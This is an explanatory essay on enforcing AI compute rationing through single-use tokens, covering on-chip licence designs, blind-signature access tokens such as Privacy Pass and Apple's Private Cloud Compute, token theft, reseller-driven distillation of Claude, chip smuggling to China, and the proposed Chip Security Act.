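A second version replaces the coins with secret keys. The manufacturer stores a list of scrambled values in the chip, and the controller keeps the keys that produce them. In a toy version, the scrambling rule is to square the key and keep the last two digits. The chip stores 69. The controller sends 37, the chip squares it to get 1,369, sees that the last two digits match, does the permitted work and erases the 69. If someone sends 37 again, the chip has nothing to match it with. (The toy would be useless in practice, because 13 also works. The post suggests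 a standard function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find a working key from the stored value.)

Erasing the entry is the closest digital equivalent to tearing a strip stamp. It also limits misissue, because someone who stole the controller's whole list could unlock only the work the manufacturer had provided for. With a stolen signing key, they could issue unlimited licences.

The drawback is that each chip has a fixed working life. The H100 in the earlier example uses a token of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in about 29 days, so it would need about 63 keys to last five years, and nobody could add more later. The post is also vague about the erasing, which would probably need "hardware erasure or something".

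The most elaborate version combines the two ideas. The chip burns coins and sends a request to a separate controller, which checks the public ledger for the burn before releasing any keys. The chip no longer has to do the difficult check, but the controller needs a reliable connection to the ledger, which would make the scheme harder to run in a sealed data centre.

### Offline licensing in 2024

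*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler method, in which the chip records which tokens it has used. Other researchers had already named the general idea offline licensing. Petrie wanted a version that would help enforce American limits on AI chip exports and that manufacturers could deliver within a year by updating firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip.

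A licence in this design is a small signed file with three entries: the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it verifies that its firmware is genuine and looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, checks that the identity number is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
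3. It records the new licence number in secure memory.
4. It adds the allowance to a meter and begins work.
5. The meter counts down. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The third step cancels the used licence, and the chip has to store only one number. After using licence 12, it will accept 13 but never 12 again. If the owner loads 15 before 13 and 14, those two become unusable.

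The allowance is measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, rather than FLOP. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was to turn chips on or off rather than measure their work finely. A levy based on cycles would have the same drawback as one based on chip-hours, since a newer chip does more arithmetic per cycle and per hour.

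The design depends on the memory that holds the last licence number. If the owner could alter that memory, old licences would work again, much as a washed stamp does. Petrie's preferred defence was a row of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, but existing chips might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would allow a new licence about every 18 days for five years.

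Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had the necessary security features but did not show how much of its secure memory was free. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. Petrie acknowledged that firmware alone would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware, and presented the update as a stopgap until stronger chips arrived in two to four years.

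### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's September 2025 design moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits and puts thousands of copies of it there. Petrie calls each copy a security block. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or one that sends data left or right. If a block has no allowance, the part it controls stops and the chip's results become useless.

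Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. It sends a nonce, usually through the chip's owner, to the authority that grants licences, and adds to its allowance when a valid licence for that nonce comes back. Each operation the block permits then lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops again when the allowance reaches zero.

This removes the need for permanent memory. The chip in the 2024 design had to store its last licence number for its whole life, but a security block can lose everything in its memory when the power goes off, because its next nonce will be new.

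The protection would fail if a block ever repeated a nonce, so Petrie estimates how likely that is, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day per block for five years. The paper gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but those factors multiply to 3.65 trillion (10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 1,825). The larger figure would fit 10,000 blocks per chip.

The slip makes no practical difference. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of 3.65 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>, rather than the paper's 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Even the chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion match is about 2 in 100 trillion. A faulty random number generator is a much more realistic worry. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness, and giving some blocks a counter instead.

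The blocks would take up little room on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The number of blocks matters because the chip's owner may be the attacker. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, and then do the same on thousands of chips. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. A government that could interfere with the chip's design or manufacture would be harder to defend against.

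### What still gets past the chip

Single-use licences deal best with copying, reuse and transfer to another chip. The table compares how Petrie's two designs handle these problems and the ones that remain.

| Problem | Firmware design, 2024 | Security blocks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a licence to another chip | The chip checks its identity number | The licence fits one nonce from one block |
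| Using a licence again | The chip remembers the highest number used | The block never asks with that nonce again |
| Saving licences for later | Possible, unless the issuer demands proof of use first | Possible only as allowance in a chip that stays on |
| A false meter | The chip compares several readings | Each block keeps its own count |
| Altered hardware | Little protection | The attacker must alter most of the blocks |
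| A stolen signing key | No protection on the chip | No protection on the chip |

A meter that undercounts would let a chip do more computing than its token allows, even with the licence intact, as if a smoker could take 40 cigarettes from a pack of 20. The 2024 design compares several meters and discards the remaining allowance if they disagree. Some honest owners would therefore lose their allowance because their meters had drifted.

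Security blocks make tampering harder, but they don't count FLOP directly. A block that directs data would count pieces of data, and one that controls an adder would count additions on its own small part of the chip. The issuer would have to convert these counts into FLOP, and a developer could look for programs whose FLOP the conversion would underestimate.

A chip's power use offers an independent but imprecise check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter in one family of its data-centre chips, and assumes an error of 5% either way, based on the accuracy of power readings from much older chips. For a run of 500,000 tokens, that is an error of 25,000 tokens either way. Different kinds of arithmetic also use different amounts of energy, which adds further uncertainty.

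Someone might also try to route work around the blocks, disturb their circuits so that a check fails to run, or edit the chip itself. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to ensure that every path passes through several blocks, adding sensors that reset the allowance, and placing the security circuits so close to essential ones that tampering would probably break both. To guard against a dishonest factory, inspectors would take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

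Nobody has tested these defences on a real AI chip. Having many blocks also gives less protection if they are all identical, because one design flaw would compromise them all. Petrie recommends mixing several types, including some that do not depend on cryptography.

The blocks cannot stop tokens signed with a stolen key, because the signatures would be valid. The US Post Office had a similar problem in 1861, when the Southern states held large stocks of its stamps. It needed new designs so that it could refuse the old ones (Lee, *National Bank Note Co. pursued methods to prevent reuse of stamps*). Chips with the public key built into their circuits could not switch to a new key.

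### How much of this exists

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative. It puts on-chip metering and built-in off-switches on the third step, "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Export controls and physical inspections are already usable.

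Ansari compares three places to put a meter. Petrie's blocks have no single point of failure, but they are exposed across the whole surface of the chip. A separate guard processor in a sealed case would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest choice is to use the counters that chips like the H100 already have, some of which count FLOP. But engineers built those counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest against a determined cheat.

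Ansari would use the existing counters where companies cooperate and sealed processors for international agreements. That seems sensible for a small levy, but the existing counters would be inadequate for a cap, because developers would have far more to gain by evading it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) states that commercial AI chips currently have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use.

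*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) presents the closest thing to a working prototype, a single-use approval gate built on a small FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The gate sits between an ordinary processor and an accelerator, the part that multiplies matrices for a language model. Software normally starts the accelerator by writing settings to it one at a time, and nothing checks that the settings belong together.

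With the gate in place, a separate board approves each job. The board encrypts all 12 settings together with a sequence number, using a key that the processor's software does not have. The gate holds the entire job until the job is verified, then checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one. It stores the new number before releasing any of the job, so a job that stops halfway cannot run again on the same approval.

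El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs that this required. It released none of 12,600 altered jobs and none of 2,100 repeated ones. A mathematical proof covers the gate's release logic for every possible input, including those with unusual timing that a test could miss. The check added about 10 microseconds to each job, and the gate used roughly 7% of the chip's basic logic units.

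This is good evidence that a small circuit can destroy an approval at the moment of use. It is much weaker evidence about a token scheme, because the tests relied on the assumptions that nobody would attack the chip physically and that untrusted software could not reset it. A reset wipes both the key and the record of used approvals, so trusted software has to load a new key after each reset. In a token scheme, the person with the strongest motive to cheat may own the building where the chips are kept, and so have physical access to them.

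The gate also has no meter, but it might not need one, because each job includes the sizes of its matrices. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, so the approving board could work out the FLOP in advance and charge for them. For matrices 10,000 numbers on each side, that is 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, and an H100 at its usual training speed would complete 200 of these jobs a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 20 million approvals a second. The issuer would have to approve jobs in large batches, which El-Hadedy's gate was not built to do.

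No published project appears to have put a licence and a meter into a data-centre AI chip by December 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If they began in January 2027, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari worries that advanced chip-making may have spread by then beyond the few companies that do it now, which would make it harder for a government to require the feature.

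### Lost connections and power cuts

A chip that needs fresh licences will stop if they can't reach it. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. The chip also has to send out its requests. With 1,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each, one chip produces 16 kilobytes of nonces per round and a cluster of 100,000 chips produces 1.6 gigabytes.

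That still fits on a memory stick, but it could trouble a developer with secrets to protect. Nonces and encrypted secrets both look like random noise, so a guard checking what leaves a sealed data centre could not easily tell them apart, and 1.6 gigabytes twice a day could hold a lot of secrets. Petrie acknowledges the concern.

Power cuts cause more trouble than lost connections. Security blocks reset to zero when they lose power, so a hospital would lose its entire year of reserve allowance. When power returned, all the chips in a cluster would request new licences at once. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would send 100 million requests. Signing machines built for the average load of a million chips, about 23,000 licences a second, would take 72 minutes to clear them even if they handled no other requests.

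Ordinary failures would waste tokens too. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes, or about 6,960 times in a 145-day run. If each failure forced one chip to restart and lose half a token on average, the developer would lose 3,480 tokens, or 0.7% of the 500,000. At a levy of $14 per token, the loss would be a negligible $49,000 or so. Under a strict cap, with tokens worth up to $2,000, it could reach $7 million. Refunds would help honest developers, but they would also reward anyone who restarted a chip and exaggerated how much of its token was unused.

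Smaller licences would reduce the waste, but the chips would have to send more requests.

### Licences refused by mistake

Having thousands of blocks makes a chip harder to cheat but also more likely to fail. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly refusing a valid licence. About 1% of chips would lose a block on any given day, or 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. To bring that down to one chip a day, the daily chance for each block would have to fall to one in a billion. Petrie expects the usual methods of testing chip designs to control this risk.

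El-Hadedy's gate made no such mistake in 21,000 approved jobs, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000. The gate also recovered from all 14,700 refusals, releasing a fresh approved job after each one.

An error at the issuer's end would be worse, because it could stop a whole cluster. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle H100s cost $200,000 an hour in rent. A wrongful refusal lasting 35 hours would cost the developer more than the entire 1% levy on the run. When a New York shop finds a bad stamp, the supplier has to replace the pack, and the shop can sell its other packs in the meantime. A token issuer would need an equally quick remedy, perhaps a short emergency licence granted before the dispute is settled.

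Slowing the chip instead of stopping it would also reduce the harm from a mistake. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated several ways to do this by restricting the memory system on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip. Cutting a memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80% and required very little extra circuitry.

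Lowering clock speeds had a broad effect, but other restrictions were more selective. Delays in one shared memory caused an 80% slowdown in the stage where a language model writes its answer, but barely affected the stage where it reads the question. Shrinking the same memory mainly slowed the reading stage. The simulations covered only inference, so the effect of these restrictions on training is unknown.

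It is also hard to choose a reduced speed that stops cheats but still serves customers whose licences fail by mistake. At a fifth of normal speed, the 145-day run would take about two years, which a determined developer might accept. Ansari describes an earlier proposal to cut unlicensed chips to 1% of their performance. The run would then take about 40 years, but for a hospital whose licence had failed by mistake, this would be almost as bad as a complete shutdown.

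### Chips already sold

Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Of Petrie's designs, only the 2024 firmware design could cover chips already in use, and their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that a government could compel them to do so, or make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Each chip could then send a signed report proving that it had the new firmware and could not revert to an older version.

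A large cloud company would probably install the update because it wants next year's chips, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose. The update would therefore miss many of the chips it was meant for. It would also have to be free of serious flaws when first released, because an owner could keep a flawed version and exploit it indefinitely.

Old chips become a small share of total computing power quite fast. Petrie cites research finding that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had security blocks from a certain date, chips without them would provide a quarter of the total after 20 months and about 6% after 40.

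But the old chips would still work after the new ones arrived, so for several years a developer could avoid tokens by buying secondhand chips. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 100,000 H100s are enough to repeat the largest known training run of mid-2026 in under five months.

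## Spending tokens on access to a model

An access token avoids most of the hardware problems of a chip licence because the model provider's server checks the token before answering a request. The chips need no new locks or meters, and customers have no physical access to them, so a provider could start using access tokens with a software update.

The provider has to record which tokens customers have spent, and it has to count honestly. It also sees customers' requests, which include medical problems and company secrets. If each token had a serial number tied to its buyer, the tokens would link all of a customer's requests to a name.

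### Signing a token without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum worked on the same problem for digital cash. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), he argued that the design of electronic payments could affect both personal privacy and crime, and that a new system should ideally address both. With a blind signature, a bank can sign a digital coin without seeing its number. Understory's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, a reader's notes on the paper, compares this to the bank signing the outside of an envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature goes through to the slip within.

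The toy key from the opening section is enough to show the method. The issuer's secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33.

1. The customer picks a token number, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2.
2. The customer cubes the 2 to get 8, multiplies by 5 to get 40, and divides by 33. The remainder is 7, which the customer sends to the issuer with the payment.
3. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power, which gives 823,543, and divides by 33. It sends back the remainder, 28.
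4. The customer divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. Later, the customer sends 5 and 14 to the server with a request. The server cubes 14 to get 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, so the signature is valid.
6. The server looks for 5 in its list of spent tokens. It finds nothing, so it adds 5 to the list and answers the request.

The fourth step works because raising to the seventh power undoes the cubing. The issuer's signature on the disguised number is therefore 2 times the signature on 5, and the customer can divide out the 2.

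The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the server has seen only 5 and 14. Comparing records would not let them link the token to a request, because token number 13 with blinding number 4 would also have produced 7 (13 × 64 is 832, which leaves 7). With full-size numbers, any token the server receives could equally well have come from any request the issuer signed.

In the toy scheme, anyone can forge a token without paying the issuer or knowing the secret key. The forger picks 14, cubes it in the toy's arithmetic to get 5, and presents 5 as a token number with 14 as its signature. Real schemes prevent this by scrambling the token number with a one-way function before signing, so a forger who starts from a signature cannot find a token number that matches it.

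### Keeping one list of spent tokens

If the customer sends 5 and 14 again, the server finds 5 on its list and refuses. But a second server with its own list will accept the token too. Ten servers with separate lists would give the customer ten requests for the price of one. Even if the servers copied their lists to each other every minute, the customer could still reuse the token between copies.

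The provider could keep a single shared list, or send odd-numbered tokens to one server and even-numbered tokens to another, so that only one server accepts each token. The list can be small if tokens expire quickly. At a billion requests a day and 32 bytes per token number, tokens that last 12 hours would need a list of about 16 gigabytes, which fits in one server's memory. Tokens that last a year would need almost 12 terabytes. But customers would want refunds for prepaid tokens that expired before they could use them.

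A dishonest provider could falsely claim that a customer's token had already been spent, and the customer could not prove otherwise. A signed receipt for every token would help. If a tax office sold the tokens, it could require providers to hand in the spent ones, then check the signatures and look for duplicates. But it would not learn about requests for which the provider never asked for a token.

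### Privacy Pass and Apple's one-time tokens

Privacy Pass is a family of internet standards for tokens of this kind. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work among four parties. An attester checks something about the customer, such as whether they can solve a puzzle that defeats bots. An issuer that trusts the attester then signs a token. The customer sends the token once to a website or other service, which checks the signature and confirms that nobody has redeemed the token before. Privacy Pass was first used to limit abusive traffic from services such as Tor, which hides its users' internet addresses.

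The service can put a fresh random value in its demand for a token, much as a chip puts a nonce in its request for a licence. The customer then has to get the token after receiving the demand. Without that value, customers can collect tokens in advance, which saves time but leaves them with a stock that someone could steal.

Apple uses Privacy Pass tokens for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, have access to the data in a request, and that the servers keep none of it after replying. The service is free to anyone with a suitable device, so the tokens ration its use but bring in no money.

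In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how devices obtain and spend tokens. An identity service confirms that the device is eligible and blindly signs a long-lived credential. The device exchanges this credential for batches of one-time tokens, then spends them on requests. An outside company relays these messages to hide the device's internet address. The identity service can identify the user but never receives the requests. The relay has the device's address and passes on requests it cannot read. The server that answers can read the requests but cannot identify the sender.

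The researchers found that they could use a "one-time" token between two and five times before Apple's system refused it. They restarted the computer to rule out a session that had stayed open. The reuse could be explained by either a delay in sharing the list of spent tokens between servers or a deliberate allowance for retries on a bad connection. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the checks. The loss is small for a free service, but if every token in a tax scheme worked five times, the government would collect a fifth of what it was owed.

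They also found a privacy gap. The answering server receives enough information to link requests made with the same credential, though this does not reveal the user's name.

### Credits for requests of different sizes

One token per request works when every request has the same price. When prices vary, a customer could instead hold a single credential with a balance. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) is a draft standard for such credentials, called anonymous credit tokens. To spend some credits, the customer proves that the credential is valid and reveals a nullifier, a number that marks it as spent. The server then helps create a new credential for the remaining balance but cannot link it to the old one. Meunier's draft *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (2026) describes a general way for a service to send back this kind of update when it redeems a token.

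Under the ACT draft, the organisation that issues the credentials must also be the one that accepts them, because nobody else can check them. That is fine for an AI company selling its own credits, but it would suit a tax much less well, because the taxpayer would both sell the credentials and record their use. The blind signatures in Apple's system can be checked with a public key, so a tax office could sell tokens of that type and any provider could check them.

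In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin made a more ambitious proposal in *ZK API Usage Credits*. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a provider.) The customer would first make a deposit on Ethereum, a public blockchain that Buterin co-founded. Each request would use the customer's next numbered ticket and include a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that some deposit covers the request without revealing whose it is.

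A ticket costs a fixed maximum, and the provider refunds whatever the request did not use. In one of their examples, a customer deposits $100 in digital dollars and makes 500 queries at 20 cents each. If each query used only 5 cents and the provider refunded the other 15, the same deposit would pay for 1,997 queries, with 15 cents left over.

Customers who use a ticket for two different requests reveal their secret key. Each ticket defines a straight line that starts at the key, and each request reveals one point on the line. Suppose the key is 12 and the line rises by 5 at every step. The first request reveals that the line is at 27 after 3 steps, which is consistent with any key. The second reveals that it is at 47 after 7 steps. The line therefore rose 20 in 4 steps, or 5 per step, so it started at 12. Anyone who works out the key can take the customer's deposit.

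This matters most when servers do not share a list, because comparing their records later will still expose the cheat. Chaum, Fiat and Naor first suggested exposing double spenders for that reason in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1988), which describes cash that shops could accept without contacting the bank. The threat of losing the deposit deters cheating only while the deposit is worth more than the extra requests. One reader of the 2026 proposal asked what would stop customers from "catching" themselves and recovering the deposit before the provider had claimed its payment, and suggested freezing the money for a while.

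A former engineer at Hugging Face, an AI company, replied that refunds are also a problem, because only the provider reports what a request cost and an anonymous customer cannot dispute the figure without giving up anonymity. He proposed selling answers in a few fixed sizes at fixed prices, which would remove the need for refunds, but customers would pay perhaps 20% to 40% more for capacity they didn't use. He also warned that the length and timing of answers could let a provider group requests by customer, however good the cryptography was. A later reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that the deposit is public, so anyone can see that the payer uses the service.

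| System | What the customer prepays | What gets used up | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Nothing, unless the attester requires a paid subscription | A token, which the service records as redeemed | The attester knows the customer; the service sees the request |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Nothing beyond the device | A one-time token from a daily allowance | The identity service knows the user; the relay sees the address; the answering server reads the request |
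| Anonymous credit tokens (draft) | A balance of credits with the provider | The old credential, in exchange for a new one | The provider knows who bought credits and reads the requests, but cannot match them |
| Zero-knowledge API credits (proposal) | A deposit on a public blockchain | A numbered ticket | Everyone can see the deposit; the provider reads the requests and knows their cost |

### Stolen tokens that nobody can trace

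The privacy of these tokens also protects people who steal them. In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) copied Apple's tokens from one Mac and used them on another that had exhausted its own allowance. The stolen tokens restored the second Mac's access immediately. All the use counted against the victim, who eventually saw a message that the service was unavailable and would probably have taken it for an outage.

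The victim had no way to cancel the tokens. The one-time tokens expired in about 12 hours, but the long-lived credential lasted for several days, and the thief could use up a new allowance each day. Apple could not have traced the thief, because its system deliberately keeps no record of who sends a request. The theft required the victim to run malicious software and, in the basic version, to approve that software's access to stored passwords. Apple confirmed the flaw, paid a reward and moved the tokens to better-protected storage in macOS 26.2. Zhou and colleagues considered this a partial fix, and Apple was working on another.

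Britain's unnumbered label stamps also carried little information that investigators could trace, whereas California's encrypted stamp identifies the distributor. Even a banknote can in principle be traced by its serial number, as Chaum and colleagues noted, so a blind token is harder to trace than cash.

Blind signatures would also make it harder to catch an insider who signs extra tokens. The issuer doesn't see the token numbers when it signs, so it cannot later pick out the ones missing from its ledger. It can still compare totals. If it sold a million tokens and customers redeemed 1,000,200, somebody made at least 200 extra. But the surplus appears only after customers have spent nearly all the lawful tokens, and 200 extra tokens would never show up in the totals if 5,000 lawful ones went unspent.

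Changing signing keys more often would shorten the time that stolen tokens remain usable. Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting the lifetime of the keys behind Apple's long-lived credentials from days to hours. Tying each token to a secret that cannot leave the device would be a stronger remedy, because a copied token would not work elsewhere. That would stop a thief, but not an owner who charges other people to send requests through the device.

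### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Most AI companies identify a paying customer's software by an API key, a long-lived password. Whoever has the key can spend the owner's money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The owner of a stolen key can at least cancel it, and the provider can see which account it belongs to.

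The largest known cases involve resold access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Resellers supplied the access, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

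The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and say that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

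Anthropic's later figures are much larger. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two counts may cover different periods, so it is unclear how much of the increase was new activity and how much was better detection. Anthropic also reported that in ten days Moonshot had passed Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

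None of this required a forged credential. The accounts worked because Anthropic had opened them, just as a genuine excise stamp passes a scanner even on a bottle of fake spirits. The harm from cheating depends on the scheme's purpose. A levy on access tokens loses nothing if the reseller buys its subscriptions honestly, because somebody has paid for every request. If the reseller uses stolen cards, the payment may later be reversed. A rule about who may use the model fails in both cases.

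Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other details of the requests. A single prompt often looked harmless, and the pattern became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived across hundreds of accounts. If the developers had used unlinkable tokens through a relay, Anthropic would have had little to study except the text and timing of 16 million separate requests. Anonymity poses little risk to Apple because a thief gains only a few days of free summaries, but it would pose a much greater risk to a company whose competitors want to copy its best model.

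Limiting each customer's daily requests would not have helped much. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple allowed about 1,000 requests a day per credential. At that rate, the 24,000 accounts, which averaged about 700 exchanges each, could have completed all 16 million exchanges within a day. Even with a limit of ten a day, the exchanges would have taken only about 67 days.

It is better to check buyers at the point of sale. An issuer of blind tokens can still require identification, and it knows how many tokens each buyer takes, though not how the buyer uses them. A reseller would then need thousands of real people to buy on its behalf, which is expensive but possible. Anthropic tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that resellers had exploited most, and by September it could require identification from any account that showed signs of resale.

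### The same token, different values

A stamp covers one pack of cigarettes, and packs are much alike, but requests to a model vary widely in size. Zhou and colleagues used up a Mac's daily allowance with one very large prompt, whereas Dittmar and colleagues got about 1,000 ordinary requests out of theirs. Thieves and resellers would have the same reason as honest customers to spend flat-rate tokens on the largest requests.

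The value of the answers also depends on who is asking. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges cost 5 cents, or $800,000 in all. If the answers saved a rival developer 1% of a $700 million training run, they would be worth $7 million to it, almost nine times the price. A 1% levy would add $8,000, too little to deter the developer.

### Models on the user's own machine

When a model runs on the user's own device, no server collects a token. On the Macs that Dittmar and colleagues tested, Apple's software proofread text, rewrote it and generated images without contacting a server. It sent requests for summaries, lists and tables to Private Cloud Compute. A meter at the server would therefore count a request to summarise an email but miss a request to rewrite it. The software routes each request without telling the user, and Apple could move more tasks to the device as its chips improve.

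The best models are still too large for most people to run on their own hardware. One reader of Crapis and Buterin's proposal argued that people who really want privacy will buy the hardware they need. Another, who had looked into it, estimated that hosting a leading model would cost around $50,000 and said memory requirements were still rising.

A small levy would hardly affect that decision. A 1% levy would add $100 a year for a customer who spends $10,000 a year on requests. Ignoring electricity, a $50,000 machine would pay for itself in five years through saved fees, and the levy would shorten that by less than three weeks. A customer barred by the government from buying tokens would have a much stronger reason to buy the machine. So would a developer that had finished training a model on answers from someone else's model, because it could run the copy on its own chips and would never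 need another access token.

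## Finding computation that never used a token

Making stamps harder to counterfeit does nothing about unstamped packs, which made up a fifth of the littered packs in New York's 2024 survey. The equivalent in computing is a chip that runs without requesting a licence. A developer might use old chips from before the scheme, smuggled chips, or chips in a country that does not require tokens. It could also divide a training run among several suppliers or describe the run as another kind of work. None of these methods produces a false token that a chip or server could reject.

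Nobody has run a token scheme, so the closest evidence comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls have a different purpose from a tax, but investigators face a similar problem in finding chips that owners have kept out of official records.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that he had spent years insisting there was no evidence of this.

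Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and overseas chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them, compared with the 100,000 needed for the 145-day training run in the earlier example.

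The court cases are smaller. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with smuggling at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Four other cases involve about $974 million of chips and servers and eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty (Faisal, 2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*). At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion, and these prosecutions cover very roughly 12% of that. Most of the charges are still unproven.

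Faisal describes the same route in all four cases. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. One front was a real-estate company in Tampa. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) likewise alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

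The chips were genuine and the first sale looked legal, much as with the Virginia cigarettes that reach New York. Industry insiders may have helped. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

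### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the Act was not law.

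The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes its main provisions, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment first.

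The same text limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. That seems to rule out chip licences, which still need years of development. The text also covers only exported chips, so it would not affect a developer in Texas.

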